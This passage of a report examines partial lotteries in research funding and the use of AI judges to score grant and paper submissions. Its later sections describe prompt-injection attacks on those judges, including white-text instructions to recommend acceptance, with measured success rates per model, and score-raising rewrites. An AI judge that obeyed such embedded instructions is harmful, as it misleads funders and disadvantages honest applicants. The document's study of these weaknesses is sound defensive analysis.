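# Partial lotteries as a defence against gaming when AI judges allocate grants and rewards

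## What does it mean to award scored funding partly by lot?

A partial lottery uses scores to decide who may win and a random draw to choose some or all of the winners. Research funders began using partial lotteries in the 2010s to supplement peer review, in which other researchers judge each proposal. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government agency to adopt one. Since 2013 it has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants, which pay up to NZ$150,000 over two years for early, unconventional ideas in health research. The scheme accounts for 2% of the Council's annual spending, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020).

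An Explorer application in those years was six pages long and didn't name the applicant. Three panel members read it, and each voted yes or no on whether the idea was viable and potentially transformative. Two yes votes made it fundable. The Council then listed the fundable applications in Microsoft Excel, gave each a random number with the Rand() function, and funded them from the smallest number up until the money ran out. An application with three yes votes had the same chance in the draw as one with two.

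The panels settled most applications before the draw. Between 2013 and 2019 the Council received 394 applications, and the panels turned down 308 of them. The other 86 entered the lottery pool, the group of applications whose outcome the draw settles, and 56 of those won funding. In 2013, 17 applications in the pool competed for three grants, but in 2016 and 2018 there was money for every fundable application, so the draw eliminated none. An application's selection probability is its chance of funding, given its score and the rule. Here it was zero with one yes vote and about 65% with two, averaged over the seven rounds, so anyone trying to cheat would have aimed to secure the second vote.

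The Health Research Council of New Zealand still runs the draw. Its *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) set three criteria, the third of which is a likely benefit to Māori health. An application enters the pool if a majority of its three assessors agree that it meets all three. The assessors no longer meet to discuss doubtful cases, and a lead investigator may submit only one application. Seven projects at the University of Auckland won grants in the 2026 round, according to the university's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026). The scheme's long-term future is uncertain because the government intends to abolish the Council and give its funding role to a new national agency, as eHealthNews.nz's *Changes ahead for health research funding* (2026) reported. *A new funding strategy for the science system*, a page from MBIE, the ministry in charge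 of the reform, mentions no plan to suspend the Council's rounds in the meantime.

### The two common forms

Explorer Grants put every application above a threshold into the draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) writes this rule as a two-line algorithm that chooses a threshold, then picks the winners uniformly at random from the applications that clear it. If *m* applications clear the threshold and there is money for *k*, each has a *k/m* chance of selection, however far above the threshold it scored.

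In the other common form, the funder funds the top applications outright, rejects the bottom ones and draws lots among the middle. *Research funder's handbook* (Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, 2022), a guide from a consortium of funders and universities, calls both forms "partial randomisation". The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, uses a statistical version of the middle draw. Its model estimates each application's quality, with a range around the estimate to allow for disagreement among reviewers. If there is money for *k* grants, the Foundation sets a provisional funding line at the *k*-th highest estimate. It funds applications whose whole range is above the line and rejects those whose whole range is below it. Applications whose range contains the line enter the draw.

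Suppose there is money for ten grants, six applications lie wholly above the line, and twelve straddle it. The six are funded, and the twelve enter a draw for the remaining four grants, so each has a one in three chance. The Swiss panels may instead fund nobody in the pool, according to *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

A funder can do much the same without a model. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), guidance from an international coalition for reforming research assessment, has reviewers sort proposals into those that should, could and should not be funded, and limits the draw to the "could" group.

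The two forms differ in how they reward a very high score. Scoring well above the threshold doesn't improve an applicant's chances when everyone who clears it enters the draw, but a high enough score still guarantees funding when the draw is only for the middle band.

Between 2017 and 2020, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, combined jury selection with a lottery in a scheme for bold research ideas. Its staff cut each year's applications to between 100 and 130, and a jury reduced these to a pool of 45 to 85 sound ones. The jury chose 15 to 20 for funding. Then the whole pool, including the jury's choices, went into a lottery for an equal number of additional places. An application selected both ways counted once, and the Foundation drew no replacement. This let the Foundation compare the applications the jury chose with those drawn by lot, which most lottery schemes do not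 allow.

Some funders hold the lottery before they judge proposals. *'Lottery First' methods*, the Research on Research Institute's programme for a meeting of funders, describes two such schemes, the Danish Villum Experiment and the German teaching fund Freiraum. Applicants send in a short expression of interest, a lottery picks who may write a full proposal, and reviewers then assess the full proposals. These schemes are not partial lotteries in the sense used here, because no score precedes the draw. A flattering proposal can still help its author, but only in the review after the draw.

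Most funders still do not use partial lotteries in 2026. *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026) reports, from an article in *Nature*, that the Research on Research Institute, which produced the handbook, has catalogued more than ten funders that use or have tested them, with 11 new cases since 2022. Awards in these schemes range from a few thousand dollars to more than a million. Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants by lot among all applications that pass a quality check. It has extended the trial to 2028. The Swiss funder can use its draw in all its programmes.

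### Why funders draw lots

Funders most readily justify partial lotteries by saying that reviewers cannot separate close proposals. Rachel Heyard, a biostatistician who helped build the Swiss model, found that the best and worst applications stood out quickly, while the rest formed what she called a cloud of "B proposals". Reviewers had started adding plus and minus signs to their grades to rank these proposals. The funding line ran through the middle of the cloud. 虎嗅网 also cites a 2018 experiment in which 43 reviewers scored the same 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and hardly agreed at all.

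Noise of this kind is a weaker argument for a draw than it looks. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder can put probabilities on the reviewers' errors, some fixed choice of winners always has an expected value at least as high as that of any draw. This is because a draw's expected value is an average over the sets of winners it might produce, so at least one of those sets must do as well as the average. They argue for randomising when a funder knows only a range for each application, cannot assign probabilities within it, and wants protection against the worst ordering the ranges allow. Otherwise, a draw needs some justification other than picking better projects.

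Fairness is the usual reason for awarding funding partly by lot. It was the strongest theme in interviews with staff at six funders about their motives, according to the Research on Research Institute's *What do research funders think about experimenting with grant allocation?*. The Volkswagen Foundation had noticed that women and younger researchers reached its shortlist but were under-represented among the winners, and that a jury of eight to ten people could not cover every field. A draw gives everyone in the pool an equal chance. It does not remove bias in deciding who gets into the pool, and CoARA adds that it cannot help people who never apply.

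Funders also hope a draw will save reviewers' time, since nobody has to rank the middle group. But funders at the same institute's workshop reported that a draw did not necessarily reduce the work for reviewers or applicants. The panel still has to read every application to decide which are fundable.

Another reason to use a lottery is that risky ideas tend to lose when a panel must reach consensus. Templeton World Charity Foundation hid applicants' names and institutions from its reviewers, but reasoned that this would not make selection committees less averse to risk, so it added an element of chance. The New Zealand council thought a draw suited Explorer Grants because the outcomes were so hard to predict that comparing and scoring proposals might be difficult or even inappropriate.

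Resistance to gaming barely features among these motives. Bendiscioli and colleagues collect eight arguments for partial randomisation from the literature, and none concerns applicants who manipulate their reviewers. CoARA doesn't list resistance to gaming among the objectives of a lottery either. Goldberg and colleagues come a little closer, citing work on how randomisation might curb excessive preparation by applicants and better align the incentives of evaluators who act strategically. The neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache also comes closer in an opinion piece for The Transmitter, *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), which names less "strategic resubmission" as a benefit. Peyrache had sat on a Canadian panel that was discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time. But over-polishing or resubmitting a proposal is quite different from deceiving the judge.

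The gap matters because the argument from noise depends on errors near the funding line being accidental. The funder loses little by drawing lots between two equally good proposals when one scored higher by luck. But if one scored higher because its author manipulated the judge, the two may differ greatly in merit, and a draw gives both the same chance. A draw might still deter manipulation by making success less certain, but that claim needs its own evidence.

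### AI judges and four kinds of gaming

An AI judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that scores, ranks or rejects submissions. In a British cybersecurity funding call, AI rejected half the applications before any human saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, the body behind the call, promised to reassess all of them, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported.

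Gaming is effort that raises a submission's score without raising the value of the proposed work. It long predates AI, and its mildest form is choosing the vocabulary, structure or tone that a particular judge rewards. Doing this for a human panel takes experience and some guesswork, but an applicant with access to the same model as an AI judge, or a similar one, can easily score a draft, revise it and score it again. Gaming can be hard to distinguish from honest editing, since a clearer paragraph may raise the score simply by making the proposal's existing merits easier to see.

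Applicants can game the judge more straightforwardly with false or inflated content, by inventing preliminary results, overstating a collaboration or promising what the project cannot deliver. A judge that reads only the submission, whether human or machine, has few ways to detect this.

Prompt injection works only on machines. The applicant adds text to the submission that the AI judge treats as an instruction instead of as content to assess. For example, the applicant might write an instruction to recommend funding in white type on a white page. The rest of the proposal can stay the same.

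Mass submission fits the definition less neatly, because no single score has to rise. The applicant submits many proposals, which language models now make easy to write, hoping one gets through. Ten proposals, each with an independent 5% chance of success, give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Under a strict ranking, ten near-copies of a weak proposal would probably receive similar scores and fail together, whereas in a lottery every copy that clears the threshold gets a separate chance of being drawn. Explorer Grants prevent the simplest version of this by allowing only one application per lead investigator.

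Applications can surge for reasons other than gaming. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807 the year before, and the projected success rate fell from 8.8% to about 4.8%. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), a summary of a *Nature* report, mentions AI writing tools among the causes. But the Council had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to those within ten years of it, which would have brought in more applicants anyway.

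### Three places where chance can enter

A funder can use chance against gaming in the award, the judging or the checking. A partial lottery uses it in the award. The judge reads and scores applications as before, and a manipulated score still counts, but a score that would once have secured a grant now gives an applicant in the pool only a chance of one. How much the manipulator loses depends on the odds in the draw and on whether an even higher score would secure a grant without it.

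A funder could also introduce chance earlier, in the judging, by keeping several AI judges, or several sets of instructions for one model, and choosing at random which of them reads each submission. Applicants then don't know which judge they have to please, and a trick that works on one model may fail on another. The award can still go to the highest scores. Human peer review already has some accidental chance of this sort. Bendiscioli and colleagues mention the make-up of the panel, the time of day and the order in which the panel considers the applications.

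A funder can use chance to decide which submissions to check, without changing the scoring or the award rule. It selects some submissions at random for close human examination and imposes a penalty if the examiner finds cheating. These checks are well suited to catching fabricated results and hidden instructions, because an examiner can find them and prove what the applicant did. They are much less effective against writing to the judge's taste, where the applicant may not have broken any rule.

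## Where do AI systems score applications today, and how accurate are they?

Funders have mostly used AI for tasks that support assessment, such as finding reviewers. *Funding by Algorithm*, a 2025 handbook for research funders, contains five case studies, only one of which, from the la Caixa Foundation in Spain, involves AI scoring proposals before peer review. According to Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, Stanford Impact Labs has tried AI in the first round of its shortlisting, where people review the results and applicants can opt out. The British cybersecurity call went further than either, because nobody read the applications that the AI rejected.

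### CRANE's triage

CRANE is a publicly funded network of British cyber security researchers. In June 2026 it offered about £580,000 for pilot projects of up to nine months, with a top award of £50,000. In the call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final ranking. It didn't name a tool or warn that a proposal could fail without a person reading it. The research topics it invited included how to avoid automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine.

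CRANE scheduled its panel for early September. On 25 September, Times Higher Education reported that the AI had rejected half the applications, and on 5 October it reported the promised reassessment. The earlier promise that people would make the final ranking had covered only the applications that passed the triage. As of 3 December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and did not mention the triage or the reassessment.

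The reassessment could show how accurate the triage was, but only if the new reviewers do not know which proposals the AI rejected and CRANE publishes the comparison.

### Screening with a human check at la Caixa

The la Caixa Foundation has used AI to screen applications to its main biomedical programme since 2023, after a trial in 2022. The programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year for grants of up to €1 million and funds about one in twenty. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the screening tool as three small language models trained on the full texts of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class, and the tool flags the proposal for rejection only if all three put it in the bottom class. Two experienced reviewers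 then check every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes on to peer review with the rest.

In the 2022 trial, the Foundation ran the tool in the background while reviewers assessed all 546 applications as usual. The tool flagged 116, of which the checkers would have kept 30 and rejected 86. One of those 86 won funding under the normal process. At a success rate of about 5%, 86 applications picked at random would have included about four winners, so the screen did better than chance, though the numbers are small.

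In live use, the tool flagged 98 of 493 applications in 2023, and the checkers rescued 35. In 2025 it flagged 122 of 714 and the checkers rescued 46, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a *Nature* report. The checkers rescued more than a third of the flagged proposals in both rounds, but they do so whenever they have doubts, so this share isn't the tool's error rate. Only one of the 35 rescued in 2023 reached the final interviews, and it did not win. The Foundation can't now count the good proposals it loses, because rejected proposals no longer go to peer review.

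The tool judges a proposal by its resemblance to past ones, so it may flag good work for being unusual. The human checkers did not reliably correct for this. In 2022 the Foundation mixed 13 unflagged proposals with the flagged ones, and the checkers voted to discard one of the 13, which later won funding. Both winners they missed that year differed greatly from what the programme normally funds.

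UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees government research funding in Britain and ultimately pays for CRANE, plans to start with a background comparison too. In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures to modernise grant assessment, which it began to introduce in October. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, a target at which the organisation "gulped", as its chief executive told MPs, according to Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*. Seven of the measures do not depend on AI:

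- limits on applications to popular calls
- larger and longer awards
- more freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess
- interviews to verify higher-risk awards
- wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals
- early rejection of some applications by staff
- a trial of weighted criteria

The eighth measure is AI-assisted assessment. It begins with a trial in which the UK Metascience Unit compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI has promised to keep human judgment central. Partial lotteries are not among the eight measures, though a programme director might be able to choose a lottery.

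A retrospective trial is safe for applicants, but it can only measure accuracy on proposals written for human readers. Once applicants know that an AI judge will score their proposals, some will write for it, and the accuracy measured in the trial may no longer hold.

### Agreement with expert reviewers

UKRI has also paid for academic tests of AI reviewing. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project by the Open University and the universities of Sheffield and Salford to test AI in four roles, including triage and third reviewer. Researchers at the same universities then compared AI and human scores in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). They ran six models on 2,267 applications to four UKRI calls from 2023, two in social science and two in engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI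 kept the applications on a secure system without internet access, so the researchers used open-weight models, which a user can download and run offline.

Each model scored an application against the funder's published criteria up to ten times, with slightly different instructions each time, and the team averaged the results. The models received only the vision and approach sections of each application. The human reviewers had more information, so the test probably understates what the models could do.

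Thelwall and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the applications in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The figures below are for the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged over the four calls, and are shown beside the figures for people.

| Comparison | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AI and the average reviewer score | 0.26 |
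| AI and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| AI and the average panel score | 0.17 |
| AI and a single panel member | 0.14 |
| One panel member and another | 0.38 |

The AI agreed with a single reviewer slightly less than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.19 against 0.24). Its agreement with the reviewers' average was higher, at 0.26, but that figure isn't comparable with the 0.24 because the average of several reviewers is a steadier target than any one of them. The AI did much worse against the panel, whose members scored only shortlisted applications. Panel members agreed with each other partly because they had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own.

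If the better of two applications is the one with the higher average reviewer score, a funder who used Gemma to choose between them would be right 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Because reviewers disagree so much, these correlations understate how closely both the model and individual reviewers match expert opinion as a whole. If the disagreement is random, one reviewer's correlation with the average of a very large group is about the square root of the correlation between two reviewers, which is √0.242, or 0.49. Dividing the AI's correlation with a single reviewer, 0.186, by 0.49 gives its correlation with the large group, about 0.38. These figures are estimates from a standard formula, not reported results, and they measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong as a group.

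Suppose CRANE's triage tool was about as accurate as Gemma, and that scores and merit both follow a bell curve. Rejecting the lower-scoring half of applications would then throw out about 24% of those that a very large group of reviewers would place in the top tenth. A single human reviewer making the same cut would throw out about 17% of them, and a random cut would throw out 50%.

Gemma's scores were also closer together than the reviewers' scores. In one of the engineering calls, its averaged scores had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, against 0.82 for the reviewers' averages. If Gemma's scores followed a bell curve, an extra 0.3 points would lift a middling application above about a third of the other applications, so an applicant who raised their score slightly could gain many places.

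Older data from Sweden gave similar results. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) compared several open-weight models with the reviewers of Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994 and found a mean correlation of 0.22. Gemma 3 27B had the highest correlation, 0.33, when given only the titles and summaries. Thelwall and colleagues report that its correlation fell to 0.24 with the full text.

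All of these models are far behind the best available in December 2026, and a stronger one might well do better. In the UKRI test, the smallest version of Gemma did much worse than the largest, although two models built to reason step by step, both slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B, also did worse than it. But disagreement among the reviewers limits how closely any model can match their scores. By the same formula, even a model that perfectly predicted the view of a very large group would have a correlation of only 0.49 with a single reviewer. Researchers would need a better measure than a few reviewers' scores to show that a frontier model judges proposals much better than people do.

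### Which flaws an AI judge misses

Researchers can also test an AI reviewer by damaging a proposal on purpose and seeing whether the AI notices, rather than comparing it with human reviewers. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, took six real computer science proposals and devised 42 ways of making them worse. They inflated budgets, compressed timetables, removed key staff, deleted the explanations of acronyms and replaced relevant partners with irrelevant ones. They then had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, review each damaged version. A flaw counted as caught if a majority of three other models judged that the review had criticised it or an obvious consequence of it.

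The reviews caught 21.2% of the flaws. They clearly identified about 41% of mismatches between the proposal and the call, 29% of the funding flaws and 21% of the timetable flaws, but only about 8% of the flaws in the team's competence and 6% of the flaws in clarity. The 41% overstates the model's ability to find flaws in proposals, because the researchers created those mismatches by changing the funder's call document. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model noticed the changes because it knew from its training what such documents usually look like.

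They attribute the poor result on clarity to language models filling gaps from context. A model that can infer what an undefined acronym means doesn't flag the missing definition. This may also lead models to overrate vague methods, since they can supply a sensible reading that the applicant never intended.

The model's average detection score was 0.29 when it reviewed the proposal in sections, where 1 means it caught every flaw, but only 0.17 when it read the whole proposal at once. A "council" of five simulated reviewers, including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, also scored 0.17, though it cost far more to run. Thorne and colleagues did not give human reviewers the same test, so their study can't show whether people would have caught more. It does show that an AI review can look plausible and still leave out serious problems. Human annotators judged most of the AI's comments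 valid, but many were about compliance matters, such as data governance, that experienced reviewers seldom raise.

### Judging the same text twice

A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so it can give the same application a different score on a second reading. Thorne and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals rather than from re-running the judge. The share was 0.50 when the model reviewed proposals in sections, 0.14 when it reviewed them whole and 0.11 for the council. With whole proposals, repeated scores for the same text had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale. If a funder relies on one such reading, chance already plays a part in who gets funded, and the funder has not set the odds.

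AI judges are much more consistent on shorter and simpler texts. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models score 996 short answers three times each. The intraclass correlation for a single run was between 0.94 and 0.98, although the models repeated the exact score only 36% to 72% of the time. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, one AI judge gave 86% to 90% of the answers the same score in all five runs.

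The contrast is partly due to the measure, which depends on how much the scored texts differ in quality. Short answers range from very poor to perfect, so small variations in the score matter little compared with the differences between answers. Thorne's proposals were six serious applications and damaged copies of them, which were much closer in quality. Applications near a funding line are also close in quality, so the low figures are more relevant to grants. However, those figures come from a single small model, and a newer one may be more consistent.

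An AI judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used a model to estimate sports fans' ratings of their experience from their written comments. The model's scores on repeated runs had a correlation of 0.992, but they agreed with the fans' actual ratings only 67% of the time.

### Random error and shared bias

An AI judge's score for an application has three parts:

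score = merit + bias + random error

A score combines the merit a funder wants to measure with two kinds of error. Random error changes with every reading, while bias recurs because something in the text, such as polished prose or a familiar topic, reliably moves the score up or down. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 AI judges on student essays, examined two common forms of bias. Severity is a tendency to mark everyone low or high, and halo is a tendency for the scores on separate criteria to move together more than the work justifies. If one judge scores every application, severity doesn't affect the ranking because it shifts all the scores alike. Halo can distort the ranking because a strong impression on one criterion counts several times.

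Averaging *n* independent readings reduces the variance of the random error to 1/*n* of that for a single reading. If a judge's single readings have an intraclass correlation of 0.14, the mean of ten has one of 0.62, by the standard formula *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Machine readings are inexpensive, so a funder has little reason to rely on just one.

Averaging repeated readings does not remove bias. Suppose application A has a merit of 4.0 but gains an undeserved half point for its polished style, while B has a merit of 4.2 and gains nothing for style. With the random error that Thorne and colleagues found for whole proposals, a single reading of each would put A ahead about 59% of the time. Averaging a hundred readings of each would wrongly put A ahead about 99% of the time.

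Using several models helps only if their biases differ. In Sandström's data, the models' mean correlation with each other was 0.34, but with the experts it was only 0.22. The models may share preferences that the experts lack, or the experts' own scores may have been noisy, which would lower their correlation with the models even if the models had no bias in common. In the UKRI test, going from five readings to ten, with a second set of instructions, raised Gemma's correlation with reviewers only from 0.24 to 0.26, which is some evidence that averaging more readings soon adds little.

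For a partial lottery, bias is the more serious problem, because it lets the same kinds of application into the pool every time.

### Where a draw is cheap and where it is costly

In Thelwall and colleagues' data, Gemma's score picked the application that reviewers preferred in 57% to 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a lottery. A funder would therefore gain little by using the score instead of a lottery to choose between two applications. The gain would be even smaller near a funding line, because the 57% to 61% covers all pairs, including those that are far apart in quality and easy to tell apart. Thelwall and colleagues still suggest that AI scores might replace random selection in some of the schemes that now use it.

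A draw has a greater downside when it includes applications that the scores can separate. In la Caixa's 2022 trial, the tool and the checkers rejected 86 applications, one of which eventually won funding. That is just over 1%, compared with about 5% for the programme as a whole. A draw that included those 86 would have given them the same chance as every other application in it.

After the trial, some of the Foundation's checkers argued that a draw among all the applications that passed the screen would be fair, and cheaper than peer review. The Foundation declined, partly because it relies on the final interviews, where applicants with top scores sometimes fail and others overtake them. It also estimated that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature, so a draw held straight after the screen would have given them about 30% of the grants.

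## How easily can applicants manipulate an AI judge?

The accuracy figures above come from proposals whose authors had no reason to write for a machine. Researchers have tested deliberate manipulation mainly on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Some of these conferences publish submissions with their reviews, whereas funders keep applications confidential. The results apply to grants only by analogy, though the AI judge works the same way in both cases.

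### Why a submission can steer its judge

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI judge as a function with two inputs: the material to evaluate, and a context containing the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. The function returns a score, a ranking or a choice. The definition separates the two inputs, but a language model processes them as one continuous sequence of text and writes its review by predicting what comes next. An instruction inside an application therefore reaches the model in the same sequence as the funder's instructions.

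Unlike a language model, a spreadsheet that averages reviewers' marks gives the same result whatever an applicant writes in the comments column. Developers train language models to give priority to the operator's instructions, but this is a learned tendency that can fail. Using separators to mark off the submission from the instructions doesn't help much. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that attacks succeeded 61% of the time with separators and about 60% without them.

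### Hidden instructions

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed the papers three times: unaltered, with a hidden instruction to be favourable, and with a hidden instruction to be hostile. Keuper counted any rating of "borderline accept" or better as an acceptance, and by that measure the human reviewers had accepted 43% of the papers.

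Five of the ten models accepted 99% or 100% of papers under the favourable instruction and none under the hostile one. The favourable instruction raised the acceptance rate of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from 54% to 100%. Without an injection, only two of the ten models accepted over 95% of papers, though Keuper writes that many do, and another two accepted 94%. A favourable instruction can hardly raise the acceptance rate of such a lenient judge, so the drop to zero under the hostile instruction is better evidence of how completely the injected text controlled the result.

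Three models barely reacted to either instruction. But between 56% and 70% of their ratings were invalid, usually because they gave a score that was not on the conference's form. These models probably ignored the injected instructions because they were bad at following instructions in general, which would also make them poor judges.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a larger comparison. They took 898 papers from ICLR and another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, and had 12 models review each one with and without a single hidden instruction. They then looked at the papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, and counted how many rose to 8 or more. These are the results for the NeurIPS 2022 papers:

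| Model | Released | Papers below 8 without injection | Of these, score rose | Of these, reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 28% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 79% | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 99.7% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 97% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 47% | 77% | 69% |
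| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 48% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 99.7% | 10% | 0% |

OpenAI's small models went from almost completely vulnerable to barely vulnerable in 20 months. Google's hardly changed in the 11 months between the two Gemini models shown. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single hidden instruction would have raised the share of all papers scoring 8 or more from 53% to about 85%, assuming papers that already scored that high still did.

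Part of OpenAI's improvement comes from stricter marking. GPT-5.4-mini gave almost no paper an 8, so most papers needed a larger increase to reach that score. But it also followed the instruction much less often, raising its score at all for only 22% of the low-scoring papers, compared with 96% for GPT-4o-mini. Results also varied by conference. The same instruction lifted 94% of GPT-4o-mini's low-scoring papers from NeurIPS 2022 but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025.

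Both studies used one simple favourable instruction, whereas Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, adapted 15 attacks to scientific reviewing and tried them on 13 models. They used 200 documents, including 30 blank conference templates, and a subset of 50 for the commercial models. The most effective attack raised the acceptance rate of Mistral Small, an open-weight model, by 86 percentage points. The largest increase was 13 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, while none of the attacks got GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini to accept more papers. Some attacks backfired. For example, false claims that other experts had endorsed the work lowered the score GPT-5 gave by about one point out of 35.

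All three studies tested GPT-5-mini, and their results are hard to reconcile. It accepted every paper under Keuper's favourable instruction, yet Li, Xiong and colleagues raised only 7% to 8% of its low-scoring papers to a score of 8, and Sahoo and colleagues gained no extra acceptances. The studies used different attacks, scoring forms and thresholds. The judge's instructions can also make a large difference. When Li, Xu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to choose between a good translation and a bad one containing an attack, it failed 7% of the time with one standard set of instructions and 73% of the time with another. A funder would have to test its own set-up, because published results for a model are a poor guide to how it will behave with different instructions.

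The newest models in these tests date from spring 2026, so none of the tests covers GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewers were using by that autumn. OpenAI's record suggests that its later models would resist simple instructions well, but Google's shows that newer models aren't always more resistant.

These three studies also used attacks fixed in advance, and an applicant who can practise may do better. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes experiments in which repeated testing against an AI reviewer made hidden instructions more effective. The improved instructions also worked on other models.

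The organisers of ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, used the same weakness to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. They hid random markers in manuscripts. In an earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues summarise, hidden text asked for a particular citation, which appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average. A model may be more likely to follow a harmless request than a demand for high marks, so one that resists crude injections may still follow other hidden instructions.

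### Rewriting until the score goes up

Applicants can also raise their scores with changes that anyone can see. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a system that revised papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments. The system could change how a paper described and framed its work, but not its experiments, figures, proofs or numerical results. They tested it on more than 500 recent preprints with three reviewing models.

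Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. The average score rose from 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5-mini. Changing how a paper presented its contribution worked much better than polishing sentences. One paper's first review criticised its two datasets as too few for a leading conference. The review after the rewrite listed the same two datasets as a strength, and the score rose from 3 to 6.

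Yang and colleagues also ran a system that revised papers repeatedly without trying to manipulate the reviewer. It gained 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.53 and 1.02 for the manipulative version on the same papers. More than half the gain therefore came from revising with an AI reviewer's feedback, which many applicants would regard as ordinary preparation. A single rewrite gained only 0.33 and 0.25 points, so most of the benefit depends on being able to revise more than once.

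Rewording only the abstract can raise a paper's score from an AI judge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers. The abstract made up about 3.5% of each paper, and rewording it took around five minutes and cost $1. Using the best of three rewriting styles for each paper, they raised the scores of about 38% of papers by a statistically significant amount. Some of these increases could be due to chance, since three tests at the 5% significance level would produce a false positive for up to 14% of papers. Where the rewording worked, it added an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4-mini.

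The GPT-5.4-mini result matters because that model had been among the most resistant to hidden instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in a submission does not stop the wording from affecting its judgement, because the model has to read the wording to assess the submission.

Rewording succeeded for more than half of the papers the AI had clearly rejected, which are the ones a funder would most want to screen out, but for fewer than 30% of borderline ones. It was less effective on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, with success rates of 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 5% for GPT-5.4-mini. Those papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read. Grant applications for small awards are often short, like the six-page Explorer forms, and consist largely of framing and plans. They are probably easier to game this way than research papers,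 though none of these studies tested that.

Newer models may still be open to manipulation. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, had GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two related models review 800 recent conference papers. The models almost never criticised the opening pages, where a paper sets out its problem and argues that it matters, whereas human reviewers directed much of their criticism there. On ICLR papers, about 62% of the weaknesses the models listed involved the appendix, compared with 8% of those listed by human reviewers. Ghosh and colleagues did not test manipulation, but a judge that checks technical details closely and accepts the applicant's account of why the work matters would leave the most persuasive part of a proposal largely unchallenged.

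### Unsound work and machine-written prose

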